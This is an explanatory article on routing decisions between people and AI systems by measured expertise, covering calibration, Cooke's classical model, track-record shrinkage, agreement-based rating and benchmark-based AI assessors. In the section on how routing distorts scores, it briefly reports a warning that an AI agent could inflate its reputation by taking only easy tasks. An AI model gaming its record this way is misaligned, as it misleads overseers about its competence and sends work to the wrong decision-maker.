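# Assessing the Expertise of Humans and AI Agents to Route Decisions

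## What routing a decision by expertise involves

Routing a decision by expertise means choosing, case by case, which of several available people or AI systems will make it, according to how likely each one is to get it right. Insurers do this when they split claims between software and staff, and so do companies that pass each customer's question to one of several language models (AI systems that produce text). The router, which chooses the decision-maker, can be a written rule, a trained model, or a manager who knows the staff. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, can act as routers or be chosen by them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes people handing tasks to agents, and agents handing tasks to other agents or to people.

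Identifying experts is an old problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up the same question for a layperson faced with two experts who openly disagree, and he distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. A router faces the same problem because it relies on a competence estimate, a number for how good each candidate is, which may be wrong or out of date.

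### Competence on a kind of case

For routing, expertise (or competence) is usefully defined as the probability that a given person or system handles a given kind of case correctly. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bases its mathematics on this definition. It divides cases into regions, such as school subjects, and gives each decision maker a separate probability of being correct in each region. Psychological research supports keeping the regions separate. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) defines expertise as superior and reproducible performance within one domain and finds that it transfers little to others. Skill at escaping checkmate, for example, does not help someone detect fraud.

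Goldman also requires an expert to have a minimum number of true beliefs, so a person who is only slightly less mistaken than a badly misinformed public does not count as one. A router can mostly ignore this minimum because it only has to choose the best of whoever is available. If even the best is very poor, though, it makes sense to look for someone else.

A hypothetical insurance office handles 1,000 claims a week, 800 of them routine and 200 unusual. An AI model and two human reviewers, A and B, could each decide any claim.

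| Who decides | Routine claims right | Unusual claims right | Claims right per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model alone | 95% | 60% | 880 |
| Reviewer A alone | 90% | 85% | 890 |
| Reviewer B alone | 92% | 70% | 876 |
| Model takes routine claims, A takes unusual ones | 95% | 85% | 930 |

An overall score is the average of the two percentages, weighted by how common each kind of claim is. For the model, that is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. An office that kept only overall scores would give every claim to A, who has the highest at 89%, and would get 40 fewer claims right each week than it could. The ranking also depends on the mix of claims. If unusual claims fell below one in six, the model would rank above A even if no one's accuracy on either kind of claim had changed. B ranks last but is better than A on routine claims and better than the model on unusual ones. In a week when A is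 away, the office can send the unusual claims to B and still get 900 claims right.

Routing then distorts the overall scores. Once the office adopts the split, A decides only unusual claims, with a record of 85%, and the model decides only routine ones, with a record of 95%. A manager who compared these records would give the model every claim, and the weekly total would drop from 930 to 880. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could deliberately inflate its reputation in this way by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest a portfolio of credentials, each tied to a specific skill. *AgentReputation* (2026) makes a similar case for agents that work on software, whose competence at debugging and at security auditing needs to be assessed separately.

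The potential gain from routing depends on how the candidates' strengths differ. Bhatt and colleagues distinguish three profiles: invariant, where everyone is about equally good at everything; dominant, where a single candidate is best in every region; and varying, where different candidates lead in different regions. They measure the potential gain by dividing the success rate from always choosing the best candidate for the region by the rate from choosing at random. For the office, the ratio is 930 to 882, or about 1.05. The gain is modest because four claims in five are routine and all three candidates do well on those.

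Real profiles can leave even less room for routing to help. In a mathematics test that Bhatt and colleagues ran, unaided people answered about 80% of elementary, 55% of high-school and 44% of college questions correctly, while Llama-3-70B, an older open model from Meta, answered 62%, 44% and 51%. The model leads only at college level, so with equal numbers of questions at each level, perfect routing by level would raise the people's overall score from 60% to 62%. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a nearly dominant profile in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model of 2025, with majority votes of lay raters on 952 test questions from eight sources. The model scored 68.9% and the raters 49.9%, and the raters were ahead on only one source, by a single question in 60. Routing by confidence added 0.4 points to the model's score,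 but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. The result might well have been different with specialists in place of lay raters.

### Advice, combination and delegation

Decision makers can share work in three ways. One can advise another, who then decides. All of them can answer and combine their answers by formula or discussion. Or the case can go to only one of them, which is called delegation.

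A person with AI advice is in effect a different decision maker from the same person alone. On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, Xu and colleagues showed raters the model's two most likely answers, and the raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the researchers could not distinguish the smaller gain from zero. Bhatt and colleagues list the person with AI advice as a separate candidate with its own probabilities.

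Combining answers can also produce one that neither party gave at the start, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out. Suppose the office decides whether to pay each claim by a majority vote of the model, A and B. If their errors are independent, the vote gets about 949 claims right, compared with 930 for delegation. But the vote requires 2,000 human decisions a week, compared with 200 for delegation, and assuming independence is probably too optimistic. If the weaker candidates also fail on every claim that a stronger one gets wrong, the vote gets only 876 right. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on the correlation between human and model errors that must hold for collaboration to beat both parties, and reports that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks.

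Routing a decision means delegating it. In the mathematics study, participants who handed a question to the AI or to another person had to accept the answer. Tomašev and colleagues add that authority and responsibility pass with the task, which makes a bad choice of recipient more serious than a bad choice of adviser. When an AI system hands off a case instead of deciding it, researchers call this deferral.

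### What goes wrong when stated confidence is wrong

The office has to estimate the percentages in the table, and the simplest way is to ask each possible decision-maker, human or AI, how likely it is to be right. Suppose the model reports a 90% chance of being right on every unusual claim but is right on only 60% of them.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. For example, about 80% of the cases given an 80% chance of success should succeed. Overconfidence is the amount by which the mean stated probability exceeds the actual success rate. Here it is 30 points. People are also overconfident. According to Larrick and Feiler, predictions people make with 90% confidence typically come true about 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points.

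Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to the cases that succeed than to the cases that fail. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Because the model gives every unusual claim the same 90% confidence, every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Real systems can have an AUROC this low. On three sets of questions about detecting deception, Xu and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.50 for every measure of the model's confidence they tried.

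Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination, or vice versa. If the model's confidence were 60% on every unusual claim, it would be perfectly calibrated on them, but its AUROC would be 0.5. A reviewer who stated 60% on every claim decided correctly and 40% on every claim decided wrongly would have an AUROC of 1 but poor calibration. A calibrated 60% is enough for the office to conclude that unusual claims as a group belong with A. Good discrimination would also let the office identify which of the 200 the model will get right and leave those with the model.

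The Brier score puts the two properties into one number, the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the stated probability of success on case i, and oᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. On the unusual claims, the model's score is 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33. A constant forecast of 60% would score 0.24, and the difference of 0.09 is the square of the 30-point error. Even a constant 50%, which favors neither outcome, would score 0.25. Xu and colleagues used the Brier score to pick a confidence measure for their router. The lowest score, 0.174, came from asking the model for its confidence directly and then applying a statistical correction.

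All these measures, like competence, depend on the kind of case. Suppose the model states 95% confidence on routine claims and is right on 95% of them. Its overconfidence over the full 1,000 claims is then only 6 points, and its AUROC is about 0.77. An auditor who saw those two figures might reasonably conclude that the model can judge its own limits, but on unusual claims its confidence is 30 points too high and doesn't help predict which ones it will get wrong.

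If the router uses the model's stated confidence of 90%, it compares that with A's 85% and leaves the unusual claims with the model. The office then gets 880 claims right instead of 930, which is ten fewer than if A had decided every claim. Overconfidence does harm when it ranks a candidate above a better one, so its size is a poor guide to the damage. A stated confidence of 84% would have been 24 points too high but made no difference, because A would still have received the unusual claims. At 86%, the office would get 50 fewer claims right, just as it does at 90%. This loss is hard to spot afterwards because A never decided the claims in question.

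### Where a competence estimate comes from

An office that distrusts the model's 90% can use other evidence. Goldman lists five things a layperson can use to choose between experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. For routing, the practical sources are credentials, tests, track records, peers' opinions, and self-report.

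Each source of evidence has a weakness. A licence shows that A once satisfied an examiner, but it is probably weak evidence of how well A will handle this year's unusual claims. A test made of old claims with known answers gives exactly the percentages in the table, but it takes up everyone's time. Track record takes almost no effort to collect, though it reflects whatever cases a person happened to receive. Colleagues often know whom to ask about an odd case, but many endorsements may count for no more than one, as in Goldman's example of a guru with slavish followers. Hoffman (2023), in *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*, advises researchers to combine at least two classes of evidence, and ideally three, and not to judge expertise by years of experience alone. Self-report seems the weakest source, since Larrick and Feiler find only a modest correlation between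 how expert people say they are and how well they later perform. Designers of routers keep coming back to it because it is the only source that can supply a new number for each claim.

The office first measures how often the model, A and B are right on each kind of claim. It also asks them how sure they are and corrects their answers against results. It uses the corrected numbers to make a rule for who gets which claims. In practice, the rule must also account for the cost of errors and of reviewers' time. The office then decides whether software, a manager or the reviewers themselves will apply the rule. It must measure again from time to time because people, models and the mix of claims change.

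## Measuring the expertise of people

Credentials, seniority and reputation are easy to look up but poorly predict who will get the next case right, so a router usually needs a more direct measure of accuracy.

### Credentials and reputation

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) compared people's reputations with their test performance in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The 123 participants worked in fields such as medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology, and ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience and more than 200 publications. Before the test, everyone rated from 0 to 10 how well they and the others in the room would do. They then privately answered five to ten factual questions from their own field, discussed the answers as a group, and answered again.

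Participants agreed closely about who the experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their peers' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 across workshops, and was high even where most people knew each other only from introductions of about a minute. Peer ratings also rose with years of experience, but they had little relation to accuracy. The correlation between a person's peer rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 for first answers and from −0.47 to 0.12 for answers after discussion, where a negative correlation means that people with higher ratings made smaller errors. None of these twelve correlations was statistically significant.

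Reputation still seems to be weakly related to accuracy. Nine of the twelve correlations are in the expected direction, and they average about −0.2. The true link is probably somewhat stronger, because five to ten questions measure a person's accuracy only roughly, which pulls any correlation towards zero. But it still looks too weak for choosing one person from a group. Burgman and colleagues conclude that only a test can identify the accurate people. Credentials may work better as a minimum requirement, since experts generally beat laypeople on questions within their field.

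Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, looked for personal characteristics that predict accuracy. They asked 76 people to make forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef, and scored the 13 forecasts they could later check. Under the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), each person gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. Members of a small group then discuss one another's answers and revise their own in private. The organizers average the revised answers.

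In the first round, before any discussion, people's age, title, employer, and previous requests for their expert advice on the reef made no clear difference to how well they did. Years of experience and self-ratings did not predict accuracy within a topic either. The ranges given by people who had published at least one paper or technical report contained about one more true value than those given by people who had published nothing, but people with more publications did no better than those with one. Colleagues had nominated 13 of the participants as experts and 6 as novices who might have some insight. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily, and the most accurate and best-calibrated participants were in neither group.

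Hemming and colleagues compared about ten characteristics and found a clear difference only between men and women. After they rescaled everyone's ranges so that they should contain the truth 80% of the time, the median woman's ranges contained it 81% of the time and the median man's 61%, although women's ranges were also wider. Colleagues had nominated 85 men as experts and only 37 women. Earlier research had also found men more overconfident, but with about ten comparisons, chance may explain part of the difference they found in the ranges.

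Groups did better than most of their members. After discussion, six of eight randomly formed groups of five to nine people were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. Pooling all 58 people who finished the study was no better than an average group. So if an office has no test results for anyone, a small panel is a safer choice than the most senior person, provided the case is worth several people's time.

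In some fields, people's expertise is hard to test. Often only one or two taxonomists in the world know a given group of coral reef animals, and nobody can check their estimates of how many species remain undiscovered. For such cases, *What is an expert?* (Caley, O'Leary and colleagues, 2013) presents a model that scores a person's expertise from 18 factors, including publications, range of methods, grants, prizes and training. Four senior taxonomists set the weights. The researchers then checked the model on seven invented careers, from a doctoral student to the world's best, and it ranked them sensibly. This shows that the score matches what taxonomists mean by an expert. It is unknown whether the score also predicts correct answers, and the workshop results give some reason to doubt that it does.

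### Seed questions and Cooke's classical model

Seed questions are test questions whose answers the assessor knows or will soon know. For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to pay a claim, the share of seed questions a person gets right is an estimate of their competence. Many experts instead estimate quantities, such as the final cost of a claim, which hardly anyone gets exactly right. The best-known method for scoring such estimates is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the 1980s.

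As Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain, each expert usually gives three numbers per question. The truth should have a 5% chance of lying below the first, a 50% chance of lying below the second, and a 95% chance of lying below the third. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The calibration score measures how far an expert's actual results depart from those shares:

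I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Calibration score = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I(s, p)

Here N is the number of seed questions, pᵢ is the expected share of true values in range i, and sᵢ is the actual share. The quantity I, called relative information, is zero when the two sets of shares match. The score is a p-value, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have results at least this far off through bad luck. Three hypothetical experts who each answer ten seed questions might score as follows.

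| | True values in the four ranges | I(s, p) | 2N × I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert C | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.311 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| Expert D | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.075 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Expert E | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 1.363 | 27.25 | 0.000005 |

Four of C's ten true values fell outside the range that should have held 90% of them, a sign of overconfidence. Only one of D's did, which is the number expected on average. The score also depends on the number of questions. If C had the same shares over 20 questions, the score would drop from 0.10 to 0.006, because chance would then be a much less plausible explanation for the misses. Scores are therefore comparable only between experts who answered about the same number of questions.

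An expert could get a high calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that covers all plausible answers and computes Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the background that falls in the expert's range i. Suppose the background runs from $0 to $100,000. If C answers $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000, and D answers $20,000, $50,000 and $80,000, C's information score is 1.15 and D's is 0.23. An expert's overall information score is the average over questions.

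A person's weight is the product of the two scores if their calibration score reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. If the ranges above were typical, C's weight would be 0.10 × 1.15 = 0.12 and D's would be 0.68 × 0.23 = 0.15, so their shares of the combined estimate would be 43% and 57%. With a cut-off of 0.2, C's weight would be zero. In the usual version of the model, the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the best score on the seed questions.

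Calibration usually determines the outcome because it varies far more between people than information does. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies by professional analysts, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. In a typical study, the best expert's calibration score was 890,000 times the worst expert's. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the experts in these studies were acceptably calibrated.

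All of this depends on good seed questions. Hanea and Nane prefer questions from the same field as the real ones, about results that will appear soon after the test. To prepare for a question about vaccination rates in 2030, for example, an analyst could ask in November about figures that an official report will publish in December. Questions about the past or a neighboring field are second best. Hanea and Nane also advise using the same format as the real questions, and they cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Anyone who helps write the seed questions can't take the test, which is a problem in a field with few experts.

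Researchers disagree about whether performance weights are worth this trouble when every expert could simply be given equal weight. Colson and Cooke compared the two methods in 33 studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when both methods were scored on the seed questions that had set the weights, but that test favors performance weights because they were fitted to the same questions. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and scored both methods on the rest, averaging over all such splits. Performance weights then did better in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

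The performance-weighted estimates won because their ranges were narrower. On the held-out questions, they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted estimates, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. Someone who mainly fears overconfidence could choose equal weights based on the same results. The winning margin also depends on an index that Colson and Cooke proposed in the same paper, and Cooke had invented the model being tested.

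Robert Clemen was the first to ask how the model would do on new questions. He left out one seed question at a time and found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended his approach to 40 studies and found that performance weights did worse on new questions than on the ones used to set the weights. Leaving out one question at a time is somewhat unfair to performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the estimate tested on that question. Eggstaff and colleagues used every possible split of the seed questions, and the truth was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions reuse the same few hundred questions, so they are much weaker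 evidence than their number suggests.

Hanea and Nane seem about right that equal weights often do well when the aim is a good best guess, and that performance weights are better when the aim is to describe the uncertainty well. A router that sends the whole case to one person needs only the ranking of experts. In Colson and Cooke's data, the single best expert's combined score was 1.84 times that of equal weighting, and the score for performance weights was 1.83 times the best expert's. Both ratios were calculated on the same questions used to identify the best expert, so the advantage on new cases would be smaller.

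### Track records and small samples

An office that learns how its past decisions turned out can use its records to measure people's expertise, but some people's records are much longer than others'. Suppose a new reviewer has decided 9 of 10 claims correctly and an experienced one 176 of 200. The raw rates are 90% and 88%, so a router that compared them would prefer the new reviewer. But ten decisions are weak evidence of competence, since a reviewer whose true competence is 80% gets at least 9 of 10 right about 38% of the time.

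The standard correction is to shrink each record towards the average of the group, and to shrink short records more:

Estimated competence = (a + number right) / (a + b + number of cases)

The numbers a and b describe a Beta distribution, a common way to represent what an assessor believes about an unknown probability before seeing a person's record. If reviewers average 80%, the office might use Beta(16,4), which has the same effect as adding 16 right and 4 wrong decisions to everyone's record. The newcomer's estimate becomes (16 + 9) / (20 + 10) = 83% and the experienced reviewer's becomes (16 + 176) / (20 + 200) = 87%, which reverses their order. The newcomer still has about a 30% chance of being the better reviewer, so it would be a mistake to stop sending the newcomer claims.

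The less people's true competence varies, the more the office should shrink each person's estimate towards the group average. If m is the group's average competence and v is the variance of true competence across its members, then a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1. The office can estimate v by taking the variance of the recorded success rates and subtracting the part that chance alone would produce. The 20 extra decisions in the example correspond to a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points between reviewers. If the standard deviation were only 4 points, the office would add 99 decisions, and the newcomer's 9 out of 10 would barely affect the estimate, which would be 81%. The group should consist of comparable people deciding the same kind of case, so the office should not shrink a specialist's short record on unusual claims towards the general staff's average.

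Shrinkage corrects for luck, but not for the distortion that routing causes by giving people different cases. This distortion can make someone who is better at every kind of case look worse overall. Suppose half of the unusual claims are simple and half are tangled. Reviewer A gets 95% of the simple ones and 75% of the tangled ones right, while reviewer B gets 85% and 55%. A sensible supervisor gives A 90% tangled claims and B 90% simple ones. A's record is then 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 75% = 77%, and B's is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 55% = 82%. More data makes this worse, because with thousands of claims shrinkage hardly changes the records and B's lead looks certain.

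If the office can tell in advance which claims are tangled, it can keep separate records for the two kinds and compare A and B on an equal mix, which gives 85% for A and 70% for B. Often it can't, because the supervisor noticed something that nobody wrote down. The office can instead assign a small share of claims at random, so that each reviewer gets the same mix of those claims on average. Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together.

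### When no one knows the right answers

Some decisions never get a verdict. An insurer may never find out whether a claimant exaggerated an injury. If several people judged the same cases, however, their pattern of agreement holds some information about who is competent. The usual way to extract it is the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It has four steps:

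1. Make a first guess at the answer to each case, usually from the share of people who voted for each option.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth, and estimate how common each answer is and how often each person gives each response when a particular answer is correct.
3. Use those error rates to recompute the probability of each answer in each case. The probability is proportional to how common the answer is, multiplied by each person's chance of responding as they did if it were correct.
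4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three reviewers are right 95%, 70% and 70% of the time, half of all claims are valid, and the reviewers make their errors independently. The first reviewer agrees with each of the others on 68% of claims, while the other two agree with each other on only 58%. The algorithm can therefore identify the first reviewer as the most reliable without knowing which claims are valid. Once it has found the error rates, it can overrule a majority. If the first reviewer wants to pay a claim and the other two want to reject it, the odds that the claim is valid are (0.95/0.05) × (0.30/0.70)² ≈ 3.5, or a probability of 78%.

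The calculation can give wrong ratings when people make the same errors. Suppose the two weaker reviewers had the same trainer, follow the same faulty rule, and always give the same answer. Each is still right 70% of the time. Their agreement with each other rises to 100%, while the first reviewer's agreement with them stays at 68%. Under the assumption of independent errors, the best explanation is that the two are always right, so the algorithm will rate them at 100% and the first reviewer at 68%. Adding more people with the same training strengthens the mistake. Seed questions can expose it if they include cases where the faulty rule gives the wrong answer.

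The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index can assess even a single person. It comes from the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau, who built on an idea of the statistician William Cochran. Their reasoning was that an expert should give different judgments to different cases and the same judgment to the same case seen twice. The index is a ratio:

Index = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination here means how much a person's ratings vary between cases, not AUROC. Inconsistency is how much the ratings vary when the person rates the same case again. Suppose a reviewer rates three claims for signs of fraud on a scale of 0 to 100 and gives them 20, 48 and 76, then 24, 52 and 80 when they reappear among other work some weeks later. The variance between the claims' average ratings, multiplied by two because each claim has two ratings, is 1,568. The average variance within claims is 8, so the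 index is 1,568/8 = 196. A second reviewer gives 40, 45 and 50 the first time and 60, 65 and 70 the second. Their index is only 50/200 = 0.25, because their ratings vary more between the two occasions than between the claims.

A low index is good evidence that someone lacks expertise, because a person whose ratings are mostly noise can't be accurate, but a high index is only weak evidence that they have it. A reviewer who judged fraud purely by the claimant's postcode would separate claims sharply, repeat every rating exactly, and get a very high score. If everyone in the office did the same, comparing their indexes wouldn't reveal the problem.

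### Testing whether an expert knows something the model does not

When one of the candidates is a statistical model, the office can also ask whether a person has useful information that the model lacks. Comparing their accuracy doesn't answer this question. A doctor who notices something important that is missing from the patient's record may still be less accurate than the model because she weighs the rest of the evidence crudely.

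*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether an expert uses information missing from the model's data. The test pairs cases that look identical in that data. For each pair, a computer flips a coin and, on heads, swaps the expert's two decisions. It then counts the errors in the resulting set of decisions and repeats the process many times. If the expert used only the recorded data, plus some random variation, the swaps should make no difference on average. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all of the shuffled sets, the expert was telling apart cases that no model could tell apart using the same data.

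Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each one. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to the hospital within 30 days. Doctors were right for 55% of patients. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, uses nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure and hemoglobin level. Admitting everyone with a score above 1, in line with clinical guidelines, would have been right for 60%. Only about 42% of all patients turned out to need admission, but by admitting 86%, the doctors missed only about 1% of those who needed it.

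The doctors' decisions appear to draw on useful information that the score lacks, although accuracy alone would favor replacing the doctors with the score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs, exchanging the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. In the other 956, the exchange made no difference because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Randomly exchanging decisions within pairs produced about a thousand shuffled sets, none of which did as well as the real decisions. One plausible source of the doctors' advantage is that they can ask patients whether they take blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

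The result covers only those nine inputs, so a model given more of the patient's record might have the information the doctors had. Admission can also affect the outcome, since admitted patients are easier to treat urgently, and this would make the doctors look more perceptive than they were. Alur and colleagues think this problem is small here because a different specialist decided on treatment and because they counted discharged patients who came back. The test also needs many closely matched cases, which are hard to find when a model uses hundreds of inputs.

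An expert can also have extra information without improving the decision. In a follow-up on the same patients, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted the patients into seven groups within which simple decision trees could not further separate high-risk from low-risk patients. The doctors' decisions still contained information about outcomes within these groups. Yet adding those decisions to the statistical prediction reduced its mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136 on 724 new patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

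The doctors' knowledge was most useful in one of the seven groups. If the hospital had consulted doctors only for that group and applied a fixed rule to the rest, it would have automated 86% of the decisions. It would have admitted 53.6% of the patients who did not need a bed, down from 77.0%. But it would also have admitted only 97.4% of the patients who did need one, which is below the 99% minimum in clinical guidelines and the doctors' rate of 99.7%.

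## Measuring the expertise of AI systems

An AI system can answer thousands of test questions in an afternoon, so small samples are much less of a problem than with people. Most published results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with automatic scoring, and developers usually report the average score. The average helps a buyer choose between systems, but routing a decision requires an estimate of the system's chance of success on that particular case.

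### The limits of benchmark averages

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that averaged 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Someone who knows only this average has to predict the same 79.8% chance of success for every problem, from the easiest to the hardest, so the AUROC is only 0.5. The average also poorly predicts the model's results on other mathematics tests.

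One reason is that benchmarks mix several kinds of task. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 benchmarks and found that a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most other abilities. Three tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same research, a model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one.

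The format of a test also affects its difficulty. A system that gets each simple addition right 95% of the time will get all ten in a set right only about 60% of the time, so bundling questions makes a test harder without requiring more skill at arithmetic. Multiple-choice questions make a test easier, since random guessing among four options scores 25% on average.

Some test questions may also have been in the model's training data. A model that has memorized the answers will score higher on the test than on new cases. An insurer can largely avoid this by testing models on its own recent claims, which are too new and too private to be in their training data.

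An agent's score depends on its tools, prompt and step limit as well as its model. An agent that can search earlier claims may spot a forged invoice that the same model would miss without the search, or with three steps instead of thirty. It makes sense to treat a model with each set of tools as a separate candidate, just like a person with and without AI advice. The office should test each agent with the same tools, prompt and step limit it will have when handling real claims.

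### The Rasch model

Item response theory predicts success on a single question by comparing the difficulty of the question with the ability of whoever is answering. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is ability and b is difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher.

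Suppose system F answers five questions with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and gets four right. Its estimated ability is the value of θ at which the five predicted probabilities add up to four, which is about 1.9. System G also gets four out of five right, but its questions have difficulties of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so its estimated ability is 3.9. Both systems got 80% of their questions right, but the predicted chance of answering a new question of difficulty 3 correctly is 25% for F and 71% for G. Five questions are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same for thousands.

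*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) describes a common extension that multiplies θ − b by a slope. The slope is larger for questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones more sharply. If every slope is 1, the result is the Rasch model.

Item response theory has two drawbacks for routing. It normally estimates a question's difficulty from the results of those who have already tried it, so it can't estimate the difficulty of a new claim. It also gives each candidate only one ability, so whoever is better on one question is better on all of them. This isn't true at the insurance office. The AI model there gets 95% of routine claims and 60% of unusual ones right, which makes unusual claims about 2.5 units harder. Reviewer A gets 90% of routine claims right and should therefore get only 42% of unusual ones right, but actually gets 85% right.

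### Ability profiles and assessors

Zhou and colleagues address both problems with a method called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. It rates each question on 18 demands, from the question alone. Eleven are cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. A rubric for each demand describes levels from 0 to 5 or above, with three examples of each level.

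For example, in a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Five people also rated a sample, and the correlation between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 across the 18 demands.

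The next step is to run a system on the rated questions and plot its success rate against the level of each demand. For logical reasoning at level 3, for example, the plot uses only questions rated 3 or lower on every other demand, so that a failure is less likely to have another cause. The system's ability on each demand is the level at which a curve fitted to the plot crosses 50%. The 18 abilities make up its profile. A system with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a question that demands 4, even if its other abilities are more than sufficient.

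Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor, a separate model that estimates the probability that a particular system will succeed. Their assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard it is to guess the answer. They compared it with two assessors that learned directly from the wording of the question. One used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers, and the other was a small Llama model that they trained further for this task.

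| Basis of the prediction | AUROC on familiar tasks | AUROC on new tasks | AUROC on new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Further-trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

These are averages over 15 language models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. On familiar tasks, the Llama assessor did as well as the demand ratings, but training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the random forest took four seconds on an ordinary computer chip. On new benchmarks, the embedding assessor did slightly worse than chance. The ratings also gave well-calibrated predictions, with an average gap between predicted and actual success rates of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks.

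The ratings' AUROC fell on new benchmarks, mainly for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, it fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think the battery has too few very hard questions to show where the best models start to fail. If so, the battery probably predicts today's much stronger systems less well unless someone adds harder questions.

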